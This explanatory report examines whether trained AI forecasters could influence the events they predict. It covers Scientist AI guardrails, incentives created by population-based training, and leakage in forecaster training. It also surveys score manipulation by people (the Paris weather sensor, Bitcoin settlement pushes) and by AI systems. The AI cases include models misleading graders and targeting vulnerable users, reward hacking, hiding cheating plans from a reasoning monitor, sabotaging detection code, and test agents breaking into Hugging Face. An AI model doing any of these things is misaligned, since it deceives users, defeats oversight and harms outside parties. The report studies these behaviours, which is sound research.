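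The scaffold also uses the predictor as a *guardrail*. Designers name a harmful event H, and the predictor estimates its probability p twice, once assuming the scaffold releases an answer and once assuming it withholds the answer. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), by a set amount. An increase in p from 1 to 2 per cent, for example, raises the log-odds by about 0.7.

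This wouldn't help the hospital patient if people without a forecast also got no extra care, because publishing 70 per cent would leave the patient no worse off than publishing nothing. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where withholding an answer is itself risky need separate analysis.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

Even if the best solution is honest, training may stop before it gets there, and the remaining errors might be in the worst places. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering anything. Their main theorem is that, at every step of training,

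probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors are defined by sorting possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss. R_shell is the largest share of any band's predictors that are dangerous before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

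The proof is short. In each band, training leaves a dangerous share of at most C_bad times the original share, which is at most R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the bound. But the same inequality could hold for a training process that nearly always produced dangerous predictors, because C_bad would be enormous. So the theorem is reassuring only if C_bad and R_shell are both small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but do not prove.

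They argue that serious harm from R_shell requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors may well have a common cause. If one predictor in 10,000 in some band generally underrated psychological harm, that predictor might make all the errors together, and R_shell would then be at least one in 10,000. The design requires training to include a minimum share of questions about harm, so such a bias would at least raise the loss. They also concede that their sparsity argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions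 where the loss hardly changes and there are many predictors.

For C_bad, the argument relies on consequence-invariance. If nothing in training points towards dangerous predictors, training can favour them only if being dangerous happens to correlate with something training does respond to, such as the size of an error. This makes a very large C_bad less likely but doesn't give a value for it.

Nobody can currently compute either factor. Testers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not confirm the claim. The most important bands are the hardest to sample, since a network with random settings almost never predicts well.

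Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the claim about C_bad. If enough computing power brings the predictor arbitrarily close to the posterior, the deployed system becomes as safe as one using the posterior. This still assumes that the guardrail is adequate when its estimates are honest. It may not be, because many answers could each add an acceptable risk but together add too much.

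The safety claims do not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or misuse by people. They also do not cover manipulated datasets, hostile queries, agents built on top of the predictor, or several predictors that influence one another. The last exclusion would apply to the two newspapers whose oracles learn from each other's forecasts. The design is also unfinished. The paper specifies what the software that separates claims from observations must do but does not provide an algorithm.

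### Asking about facts that nobody observed

The haulage company also wanted to know whether the old bearing was cracked. If human graders score the answers, the system may learn to predict their verdicts. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that good feedback alone can't rule this out. Scientist AI would learn about such questions without anyone grading the answers.

For each claim somebody makes in the dataset, training must include the claim's truth as a possible reason they made it. A component called the *explainer* proposes statements that might explain the data, and the predictor assigns a probability to each one. Training penalises probabilities that conflict with one another or explain the data badly. The company can then ask whether the bearing was cracked, rather than what a contractor would say about it.

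The answer is useful only if "the bearing was cracked" keeps its ordinary meaning inside the system. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one fact about the bearing can explain measurements, repair bills and remarks by many people, while a distorted meaning would need a more complicated explanation. This argument is good when the evidence is varied, but if every record came from the contractor's own files, "the contractor recorded a crack" might explain the data equally well. They treat the ordinary meaning as an assumption that developers should test, for example by checking whether answers change when someone paraphrases or translates the question.

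They also acknowledge that a network might contain beliefs it can't express as statements, so they call the problem only partly solved. The safety bound doesn't require a full solution, because it counts any predictor that hides what it knows and causes enough harm as dangerous. In those cases, safety again depends on C_bad and R_shell.

### How selection can reveal an incentive

The disagreement over whether accuracy training is dangerous is largely about whether real training rewards influence over events. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied this in small simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve a learner's score. A present incentive is *hidden* if the learner would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience, and *revealed* if it would.

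In the prediction test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no randomness at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but can reduce the error at the next step by more than that. The learner passes if it keeps predicting zero anyway.

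Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, with small random changes to settings such as how fast they learn. With large populations, the learners often failed. They were scored the same way as before, but a learner that happened to predict above 0.5 made its next step easier, and selection could then copy that learner.

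In another test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point on the next move. The agent was meant to maximise only its score on the current move, so it should never have cooperated. Agents trained in the ordinary way again behaved as intended, but those trained with population-based training often cooperated.

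This happened even when selection took place after every move, so it did not depend only on rewarding longer-term results. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favoured cooperation because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, and so tends to have a higher score. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, could fail for a similar reason without any outer selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, although its settings gave future rewards no weight. A developer therefore can't assume that a system will ignore the future just because its objective excludes future rewards.

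Their remedy was *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes the next step easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the first gains no advantage over the others. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its original level in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every move, in which agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

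Context swapping did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation, where showing users an article made them more interested in similar ones and affected which kinds of users stayed. Population-based training of 20 recommenders increased accuracy faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. When Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training caused extra change only above 60 per cent accuracy, apparently because weaker recommenders could not exploit their influence.

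The simulation assumed that recommendations influence users, so it doesn't show how much real recommenders change them. It does show that a developer can reveal an incentive by changing how learners are selected, without changing how they are scored. In Hudson's later simulation of an adviser, gradient training could also produce manipulation without an outer loop, once the training signal included the forecast's effect on the principal's choice.

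### How developers train language-model forecasters

Published methods for training language models to forecast have mostly avoided this problem because they use questions whose answers developers already know. Developers try to hide from the model everything published after the date on which it is supposed to be answering. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) points out that waiting for events to resolve is too slow for training.

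*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, an online prediction market, for training. Further experiments added 100,000 synthetic questions. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last resolution date in the training set.

News articles can supply questions too. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, one language model wrote questions from articles, and another filtered and rewrote them so that they didn't give away the answers. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters was competitive with much larger commercial models. *AlphaBet* (2026) used 52,183 news questions that had resolved between August 2025 and February 2026, and kept the material the model could read about each one fixed throughout training.

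In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model using a proper scoring rule as the reward. They report that its Brier score improved by 27 per cent, its calibration error halved, and it did better than a model seven times its size.

These projects use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The outcomes are already fixed, so the model's answers can't change them. If a question is about a bridge that reopened last May, the program scores any answer against that fact. In Chan's model, α is zero during training, so the best report is an honest one. Reinforcement learning can reward influence in other settings, but when the questions are settled, it doesn't reward influence over the events they ask about.

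This doesn't make the resulting systems disinterested in the way Bengio and colleagues intend. The forecasters start from language models that learned to imitate human writing, while a Scientist AI predictor would not. As Rubi and Johannes argued, historical questions also can't show whether a system would use its influence if it had any.

Training on settled questions also rewards a model for finding answers that developers failed to hide. Sometimes the model can infer the answer from the question's wording. Suppose a developer collects resolved questions in June, and one asks whether the bridge will reopen before December. The question could only have resolved by June if the bridge had already reopened, so the answer must be yes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* warns about questions of this kind.

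Other leaks come from the background material. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), the models read summaries about 512 market questions, with two versions for each question. A note added in October 2026 reports that 8 of the 1,024 summaries contained the market price at forecast time or a figure close to it. Four of them affected the main published comparison. Because the reward for any question could not fall below −5, these four could change the gap between two models by at most 5 × 4/512, or about 0.04. The trained models beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older commercial model that had read the same summaries, by 0.2 to 0.3, so the leaks don't explain the result.

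Leaks are harder to control if the model does its own research. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let a model search the web while it trained on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Several layers of filters were meant to block anything published after each question's cutoff date. With a reward based on the Brier score, calibration improved by 30 to 40 per cent, and average searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

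On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254 on a version of Brier loss, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. Over the whole test, this lead adds up to about the average loss on two questions. Luck could easily explain it, and so could two leaked answers that only the trained model had learned to use. It seems safer to treat the models as about equally accurate, which is still impressive given that the trained one cost about 5 per cent as much to run.

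### What changes when forecasts are live

Asking about events that haven't happened yet removes the risk of leaked answers. But if people read the forecasts and act on them, the developer may use the results in a way that rewards the predictor for influencing events.

Suppose the company trains its model on new bridges as the results come in. As in Chan's earlier example, each bridge would have a 0.6 chance of reopening without a forecast, and α is 0.3. If the training program moves each forecast towards what happened and treats the outcome as fixed, the forecasts will settle at the honest report of 0.6. If it instead publishes slightly different forecasts for different bridges and favours those that score best, they will settle at 0.675, because the scores then reflect the forecasts' effects on the outcomes.

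The program could also have the model write eight answers about the same bridge, publish one at random, and compare each answer's score with the average of the eight. This brings it back to about 0.6. A published answer that makes the bridge more predictable improves all eight scores, so it gains no advantage over the others, much as in context swapping. Knowing that a system learns from live results is therefore not enough to tell whether its training rewards influence. These results are calculations from Chan's model, not tests of real forecasters.

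Retraining on influenced data can change events even if nothing rewards influence. In a comment on Maxwell's post, Vanessa Kosoy describes a learner that predicts A or B at random, in proportion to its estimate of how often each occurs. If it predicts A, A happens 99 per cent of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. The learner doesn't account for the effect of its predictions. B happens slightly more often than the learner predicts it, so the learner raises its estimate of B, and in the long run it predicts B every time.

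With these numbers, a learner that averages over all its past data changes extremely slowly. It needs about 2^100 times as much data as it started with to halve how often it predicts A. If it instead retrains each round on a large batch of only the latest results, it needs about 69 rounds. The drift also doesn't depend on seeking a lower loss. If predictions of B also failed 1 per cent of the time, the learner would be right 99 per cent of the time whatever it predicted, but it would still drift until it predicted each outcome half the time.

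Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add the results of deployed forecasts to the dataset for a later training run. If the dataset also recorded what had been published, their predictor could learn that the forecasts helped cause the results, and so could avoid Kosoy's drift. Without that record, it might make the same mistake as Kosoy's learner.

Developers may also use live results to choose which checkpoint to keep. Bengio and colleagues explicitly forbid this because it favours versions whose forecasts change events in ways that improve their scores. The size of the advantage depends on how much the forecasts influence events. Suppose α is 0.3 and two versions forecast for separate sets of bridges, one reporting 0.6 and the other exaggerating to 0.675. The exaggerating version has a lower expected loss, but only by about 0.002, so each version would have to answer roughly 20,000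 questions to give the exaggerating one a 95 per cent chance of scoring better. With α at 0.6, a version that reports certainty needs only about 60 questions to have the same chance.

Choosing once between two versions whose forecasts have little influence is unlikely to do much harm. The risk is greater if a developer repeatedly selects from hundreds of versions whose forecasts affect important decisions, a process much closer to population-based training.

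A developer could still test versions on live questions by sealing their forecasts until the events resolve, as the counterfactual oracle does when it hides an answer. If a model can act only through its answers, a sealed forecast can't attract crews to a bridge or frighten a bank's depositors, so exaggerating would only worsen the model's score. Sealing also sacrifices little, because nobody needs to read a test forecast in advance. Bengio and colleagues set a stricter rule that lets developers choose checkpoints only by measures taken from the fixed dataset. But neither rule covers customers, who will probably choose between competing forecasters by their published records.

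## What people and AI systems have done to raise a score

Prediction markets are a good place to see whether people use dishonest methods to raise a score, because they pay cash for correct forecasts, sometimes within minutes, and some of them settle bets using records that an ordinary person could tamper with. For AI systems, the best evidence comes from training and testing, where a program scores many attempts and developers can read what the system did afterward.

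### The Paris temperature sensor

Polymarket takes bets on the highest temperature in Paris on a given day. In early April 2026, it settled them using readings from an automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The station belongs to Météo-France, the national weather agency.

In France, temperatures on 6 April had averaged about 18°C all afternoon when the reading suddenly rose to 22°C around 7 pm, then dropped back. It reached 22°C again on 15 April. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that one winning bet on 22°C paid $14,000 the first time and another paid $20,000 the second.

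The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that the temperature on 15 April had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity fell sharply at about the same time. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that 18°C would not be the day's highest temperature. The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in total, and each drew more than double the usual betting for Paris that month.

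The complaint Météo-France made to the airport police alleges tampering with an automated data processing system. The winnings alone are weak evidence of this, because somebody wins every bet. But DL News also reports that several of the big winners were new accounts, and that Météo-France based its complaint partly on physical findings about one of its instruments. These details make an ordinary data error less likely. People on a weather forum speculated about a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody has confirmed the cause.

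Polymarket switched its Paris bets to the station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April. On 4 May the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation and gave it to the national office against cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. Polymarket said it was in dialogue with the unit. In July ANJ still wrote only that the sensors "may have been hacked". The Straits Times' *France blocks access to betting site Polymarket*, an agency report from the same month, treats the hacking as established. No court ruling has been reported, so the tampering is still only suspected, as is any link between the winners and the sensor.

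If the suspicion is right, somebody raised a score by changing the temperature record. Suppose a meteorologist had said at 6 pm on 15 April that there was a 0.01 chance of a 22°C high. She would have understood the weather very well, but her Brier loss would have been 0.98 because the record showed a 22°C high.

Members of Infoclimat, a climate association, flagged both spikes in the readings, as did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who watches the station because his firm certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport. None of them had designed the bet. The airport also uses the readings to operate safely, so a false one could have harmed people who had never heard of the bet. Moving the bet to Le Bourget protects the record at Charles de Gaulle, but bettors still have a reason to tamper because data from a single airport still settles the question.

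A record can also depend on a person, who can be pressured to change it. The Straits Times reports that an Israeli journalist said Polymarket users pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. By his account, they did not succeed. He had in effect become a grader without seeking the role, much like the clerk who has to rule on whether the bridge has reopened.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

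The Paris case involves two evenings and a few accounts. There is much more evidence from Polymarket's bets on whether Bitcoin's price will be at or above its starting level five minutes later. Each contract pays $1 if it wins and nothing if it loses. The settlement price comes from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges.

A trader can win such a bet without tampering with Chainlink. If she holds "up" contracts and the price is slightly too low for them to pay out, she can push it high enough by buying Bitcoin in the last few seconds. Chainlink then correctly reports a price she has moved. She probably loses a little on the Bitcoin but may win much more on the contracts.

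Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for settlement manipulation on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, by comparing trading before and after the five-minute contract launched on 12 February 2026. After the launch, net order flow in the last ten seconds before settlement was about 50 per cent higher. In the 6 per cent of cases where the odds were near even just before the close, the increase was 3.9 times as large as in the rest.

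Within ten seconds, the price reversed about a quarter of its move in the near-even cases and a tenth in the others. If the late buyers had been reacting to real news about Bitcoin's value, the price should have stayed where they had moved it.

The paper then picks out the 10 per cent of five-minute periods with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600 in all. This selection doesn't use the odds or the result. In near-even periods, when the late trading went against the favourite, the underdog won 65 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent in normal periods. When the market gave one side a 90 to 100 per cent chance, that side normally lost 1 per cent of the time, but it lost 34 per cent of the time when a late push went against it.

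This would greatly worsen an honest forecaster's score. If she gave the favourite a 0.95 chance in all those lopsided cases, her average Brier loss would be about 0.01 in normal periods and 0.31 in periods with a push against the favourite. In those latter periods, she would have done better to answer 0.5 every time, even though 0.95 was a sensible forecast given everything that had happened up to the last ten seconds.

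The gains and losses were large for such a small market. In the median period, people traded about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and about $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Dai and colleagues identify 821 likely manipulators among roughly 243,000 wallets, or about one in 300. Over two months, these wallets made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods and broke even in the others. In the same suspicious periods, retail traders lost $7.6 million, and market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million.

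The paper identifies manipulators by their profits in the suspicious periods, so the $8.2 million may include the profits of wallets that were just lucky, like the top scorer among 1,000 forecasters. The same problem affects the paper's comparison of 921 wallets, which made $7.4 million in the 79 days before Polymarket changed its rules and $8,000 in the 79 days after. A group chosen for its past winnings would probably have won less even without the rule change. The evidence from order flow and overturned results doesn't have this problem, and it seems enough to show that manipulation was common, even if the exact number of manipulators is uncertain.

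A more innocent explanation is *hedging*, in which someone who has sold contracts buys Bitcoin to offset the risk. Dai and colleagues reject it for two reasons. First, late pushes overturned the result a third of the time when one side was nearly certain to win. In those cases a small move in Bitcoin hardly changes the contract's value, so there is almost nothing to hedge. Second, a hedger would build up a position gradually, whereas these orders came in a burst at the end.

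People did not always cheat where they could. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled by the same rule, but late order flow rose by only about 7 per cent, with no detectable effect on the price. This may be because, in the paper's model, ordinary trading over a longer period moves the price further from the threshold, so a push of a given size is less likely to decide the bet.

Polymarket announced a rule change on 30 July, about two weeks after the press reported the study. From 7 August it settled the contract on an average price, and from 14 August that average covered the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. The unusual trading largely disappeared, and late pushes against the favourite succeeded no more often than in normal periods. Dai and colleagues also looked for signs that manipulators had started spreading their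 orders over the whole minute and found none.

Economists had previously worried little about manipulation in prediction markets. Hanson and Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can even make prices more accurate, because her mistaken trades give informed traders more to gain. Their argument applies when a manipulator pushes the forecast away from the truth and others can profit by pushing it back. The Bitcoin traders instead moved the outcome towards their forecast, so someone who knew only Bitcoin's underlying value would lose money by betting against them.

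The manipulation may also be hard to detect with the usual measures of a healthy market. In the paper's model, market makers on the Bitcoin exchange come to expect that some late orders carry no information. They then have less reason to fear trading against somebody better informed, so they offer better terms. The market becomes more liquid, meaning that people can trade more easily, but its closing price is a poorer guide to what Bitcoin is worth. The manipulator also has a reason not to push the price every time, because the more often market makers expect her to do so, the less each push moves it.

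### Training on human approval

AI systems have learned to influence graders too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. They then gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long passages, both with known solutions, so the researchers could tell when the judges were wrong.

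Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18.3 points on the programming problems. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. On the reading questions, they learned to pick or invent supporting evidence and to argue more consistently for a wrong answer. On the programming problems, they produced code that was harder to read and that passed the tests people tended to try.

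To see what this does to a grader's approval, suppose half of a system's answers are right and people accept 80 per cent of the right ones. If they also accept 40 per cent of the wrong ones, two thirds of the accepted answers are right. If they accept 64 per cent of the wrong ones, the figure falls to 56 per cent, which is not much better than ignoring the graders altogether. (The starting rates are only an illustration.)

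People with an hour to spend would presumably catch more errors than these judges did under their time limit, but paid graders rarely have that long. A haulage company's clerk who had to grade 200 answers in an afternoon would be under similar time pressure.

In the other experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models directly on users' reactions. Another language model played the users, in settings such as therapy and help with bookings. Some simulated users were easy to win over by dishonest means. The trained models reliably learned to win them over this way, for example by claiming that a failed booking had gone through, or by encouraging a harmful habit that the user wanted to keep.

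The models learned to do this even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. They identified those users from cues, manipulated them, and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who checked only a small random sample could therefore easily miss every vulnerable user. Further safety training and filtering by another model helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

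Because the users were simulated, the experiment is weak evidence of how often real people would reward such behaviour. It does show that training can teach a model a dishonest strategy that works on a small minority of users. This is more worrying than a strategy that works on everybody, because a model that lied to everyone would soon get caught.

### Reward hacking in real training

*Reward hacking* is the usual name for behaviour that raises an AI system's reward without achieving what its developers wanted. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into levels by what the system exploits. The lowest level is exaggerating surface features that tend to earn approval, such as length or flattery. The next is skipping the work, for example by guessing an answer and inventing the reasoning. The higher levels are manipulating the judge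 and altering the tests or logs that people use to check the system.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, give an example of the lowest level. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward rose steadily during training, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 per cent, the same as guessing, to 7.2 per cent.

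The model had mostly stopped giving answers. It was supposed to put its answer on the last line, but the share of responses with an answer that the researchers' program could read fell from 90 per cent before training to 10.9 per cent afterwards. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, while the set-up cut every response off at 256 tokens (word fragments, so fewer than 256 words). The responses grew until they reached this limit, and the answer line was cut off. The model answered only about 35 questions, and got 65.7 per cent of them right.

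Sahoo and Shenk also prove that such a reward never favours committing to an answer. They acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish a learned habit of not answering from answers that were cut off for length. Either way, the experiment isn't good evidence that a system will choose a dishonest route over an honest one, because correct answers earned no reward. Better evidence comes from training that would also have rewarded real success.

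*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that the AI company OpenAI was training on programming tasks. The model found ways to make a program finish before the tests had run, which the scorer counted as a pass. These tricks worked in most of the training tasks and spread until the developers fixed the flaw. A second model that read the first model's written reasoning caught 95 per cent of these hacks, compared with 60 per cent for a monitor that saw only the first model's actions.

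The researchers then penalised the model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough training, it kept cheating but stopped writing the plan down. Cundy and Gleave found the same problem with lie detectors, but this model was much closer to the ones that companies sell.

METR, an organisation that tests what advanced AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3, a model OpenAI had released, cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30 per cent) at a set of AI research tasks. When asked to make some code run faster, it returned an answer that the scorer had already worked out, and it interfered with the timing. On a larger set of general software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7 per cent).

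The model was over 40 times as likely to cheat in the research tasks as in the others. METR thought this was probably because it could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. Misunderstanding the user doesn't seem to explain the cheating. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted behaviour like this, it answered no every time.

Wang and colleagues call reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimising against a simplified measure. That fits the research tasks better than the software tasks, where o3 nearly always did the work rather than hack the score. A flaw in the measure may be too hard to find, or exploiting it may be harder than doing the task honestly. Similarly, the Bitcoin traders mostly did not manipulate the fifteen-minute contract.

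Learning to cheat on tests can also change how a system behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a model several ways to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks that the AI company Anthropic had used in its real training. The model cheated on the tasks, as expected, but it also began to pretend to share its developers' aims and to cooperate with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time.

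The researchers had told the model about the hacks and chosen tasks where those hacks worked, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens on its own. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but mostly did not go on to misbehave in other ways. If the same holds for forecasters, the harm from rewarding a false record may depend partly on how the forecaster understands the rules. One who edits the road-closures page because she thinks it is allowed would be less likely to falsify the accounts than one who knows it is fraud.

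### Two findings from METR in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were cheating often enough to interfere with measurements of their abilities. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated, and that it did not consider the result robust.

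Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails in three. If METR counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40 per cent and the model's time horizon is below eight hours. If METR counts cheating as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is above eight hours. If it excludes the three cheating attempts, the rate is 57 per cent.

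An attempt in which the model cheated can be counted as a failure, counted as a success or discarded, and none of these is obviously right. The model might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it assumes that the tasks on which the model cheats are about as hard for it as the others, but it may well cheat more on the ones it can't do. A company deciding whether to trust the model with a week's work would probably do best to count cheating as failure, even if the model could have done the task honestly.

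In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. It concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and that stealing the answers seemed to matter less.

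Wanting to know how a scorer works is not dishonest. A careful forecaster would read the contract clause that defines "reopened", and the company would want her to. But the agents sought this knowledge by attacking another organisation, which no reasonable reading of their task allowed. Understanding a scorer is in one way more useful than having stolen answers, because it may let someone score well on any question, not only those whose answers were stolen.

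Two things make the incident harder to interpret. OpenAI had given the agents hacking problems, so they were already looking for ways into computer systems, unlike a forecaster who spends the day reading inspection reports. METR also had to infer the agents' motive from what they did and wrote. The OpenAI experiment on penalised reasoning shows that such writing can leave things out, though it gives no particular reason to think these agents were hiding another aim.

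### Sorting the cases

The cases involving people clearly belong to adversarial Goodhart, one of the four variants of Goodhart's law. They are cobra effects, a kind of adversarial Goodhart, because the gamblers had no reason to care about a weather station or the last ten seconds of Bitcoin trading until a market paid them for the result.

The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law applies less clearly to trained models, because it requires an agent with its own goals, and training may simply have selected behaviour that scored well. In the table, a case counts as adversarial if the system acted on its scorer or treated some graders differently from others, and as extremal if training only pushed ordinary answers beyond the range in which the score was informative.

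| Case | Goodhart variant | Route to a better score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris sensor (suspected) | Adversarial | Changing the record |
| Pressure on a journalist (his account) | Adversarial | Influencing the grader |
| Five-minute Bitcoin bets | Adversarial | Changing the event |
| Legal answers that ran out of room | Extremal | Satisfying a grading program |
| Models trained on raters' approval | Extremal | Misleading the grader |
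| Models that picked out vulnerable users | Adversarial | Misleading the grader |
| Programs that ended before their tests | Adversarial | Changing the record |
| o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tests | Adversarial | Changing the record or misleading the grader |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Adversarial | Finding out how the grader works |

Some of these labels are debatable. The Bitcoin traders changed the event they had bet on, which was the price at a particular moment. But they moved the price for a few seconds without changing what Bitcoin was worth, so one could say they changed the record instead. An average price is closer to what people want to know, which may be part of why bets on it proved harder to manipulate.

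In the table, only people changed an event to win a forecast. The AI systems manipulated tests, scorers and the people who judged them, which were usually the only things they could influence that affected the score.

### No documented case of an AI forecaster doing this

Nobody appears to have documented an AI forecaster that manipulated an event it was forecasting. The Bitcoin bets may come closest, because a program could easily place orders in the last ten seconds of every period, day and night. But Dai and colleagues identify wallets and can't tell whether a person or a program controlled each one. Even if programs placed most of the orders, they may have been carrying out a person's plan.

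There may not yet be a case of an AI system raising its score through a self-fulfilling forecast, since developers have mostly trained forecasters on questions whose outcomes were already known, and few people act on the answers. Such a case would also be hard to notice because the forecast would look like any other correct one, whereas a tampered sensor leaves a spike on a chart and every Bitcoin order leaves a record.

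A developer could test whether its forecasts change events by publishing a random half of them and sealing the rest until the events are over. In the earlier example from Chan's model, where p = 0.6 and α = 0.3, the events happen 60 per cent of the time in both groups if the forecaster is honest. If she exaggerates to get the best score, they happen about 62 per cent of the time in the published group and still 60 per cent in the sealed group. The developer would need roughly 7,400 questions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If α were 0.6, she would claim certainty and raise the chance of the event to 84 per cent, and about 50 questions in each group would be enough.

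A developer that withheld half of the forecasts could fairly easily find out whether a forecaster was changing events a great deal. But small distortions could continue for years without anyone being able to show they existed.
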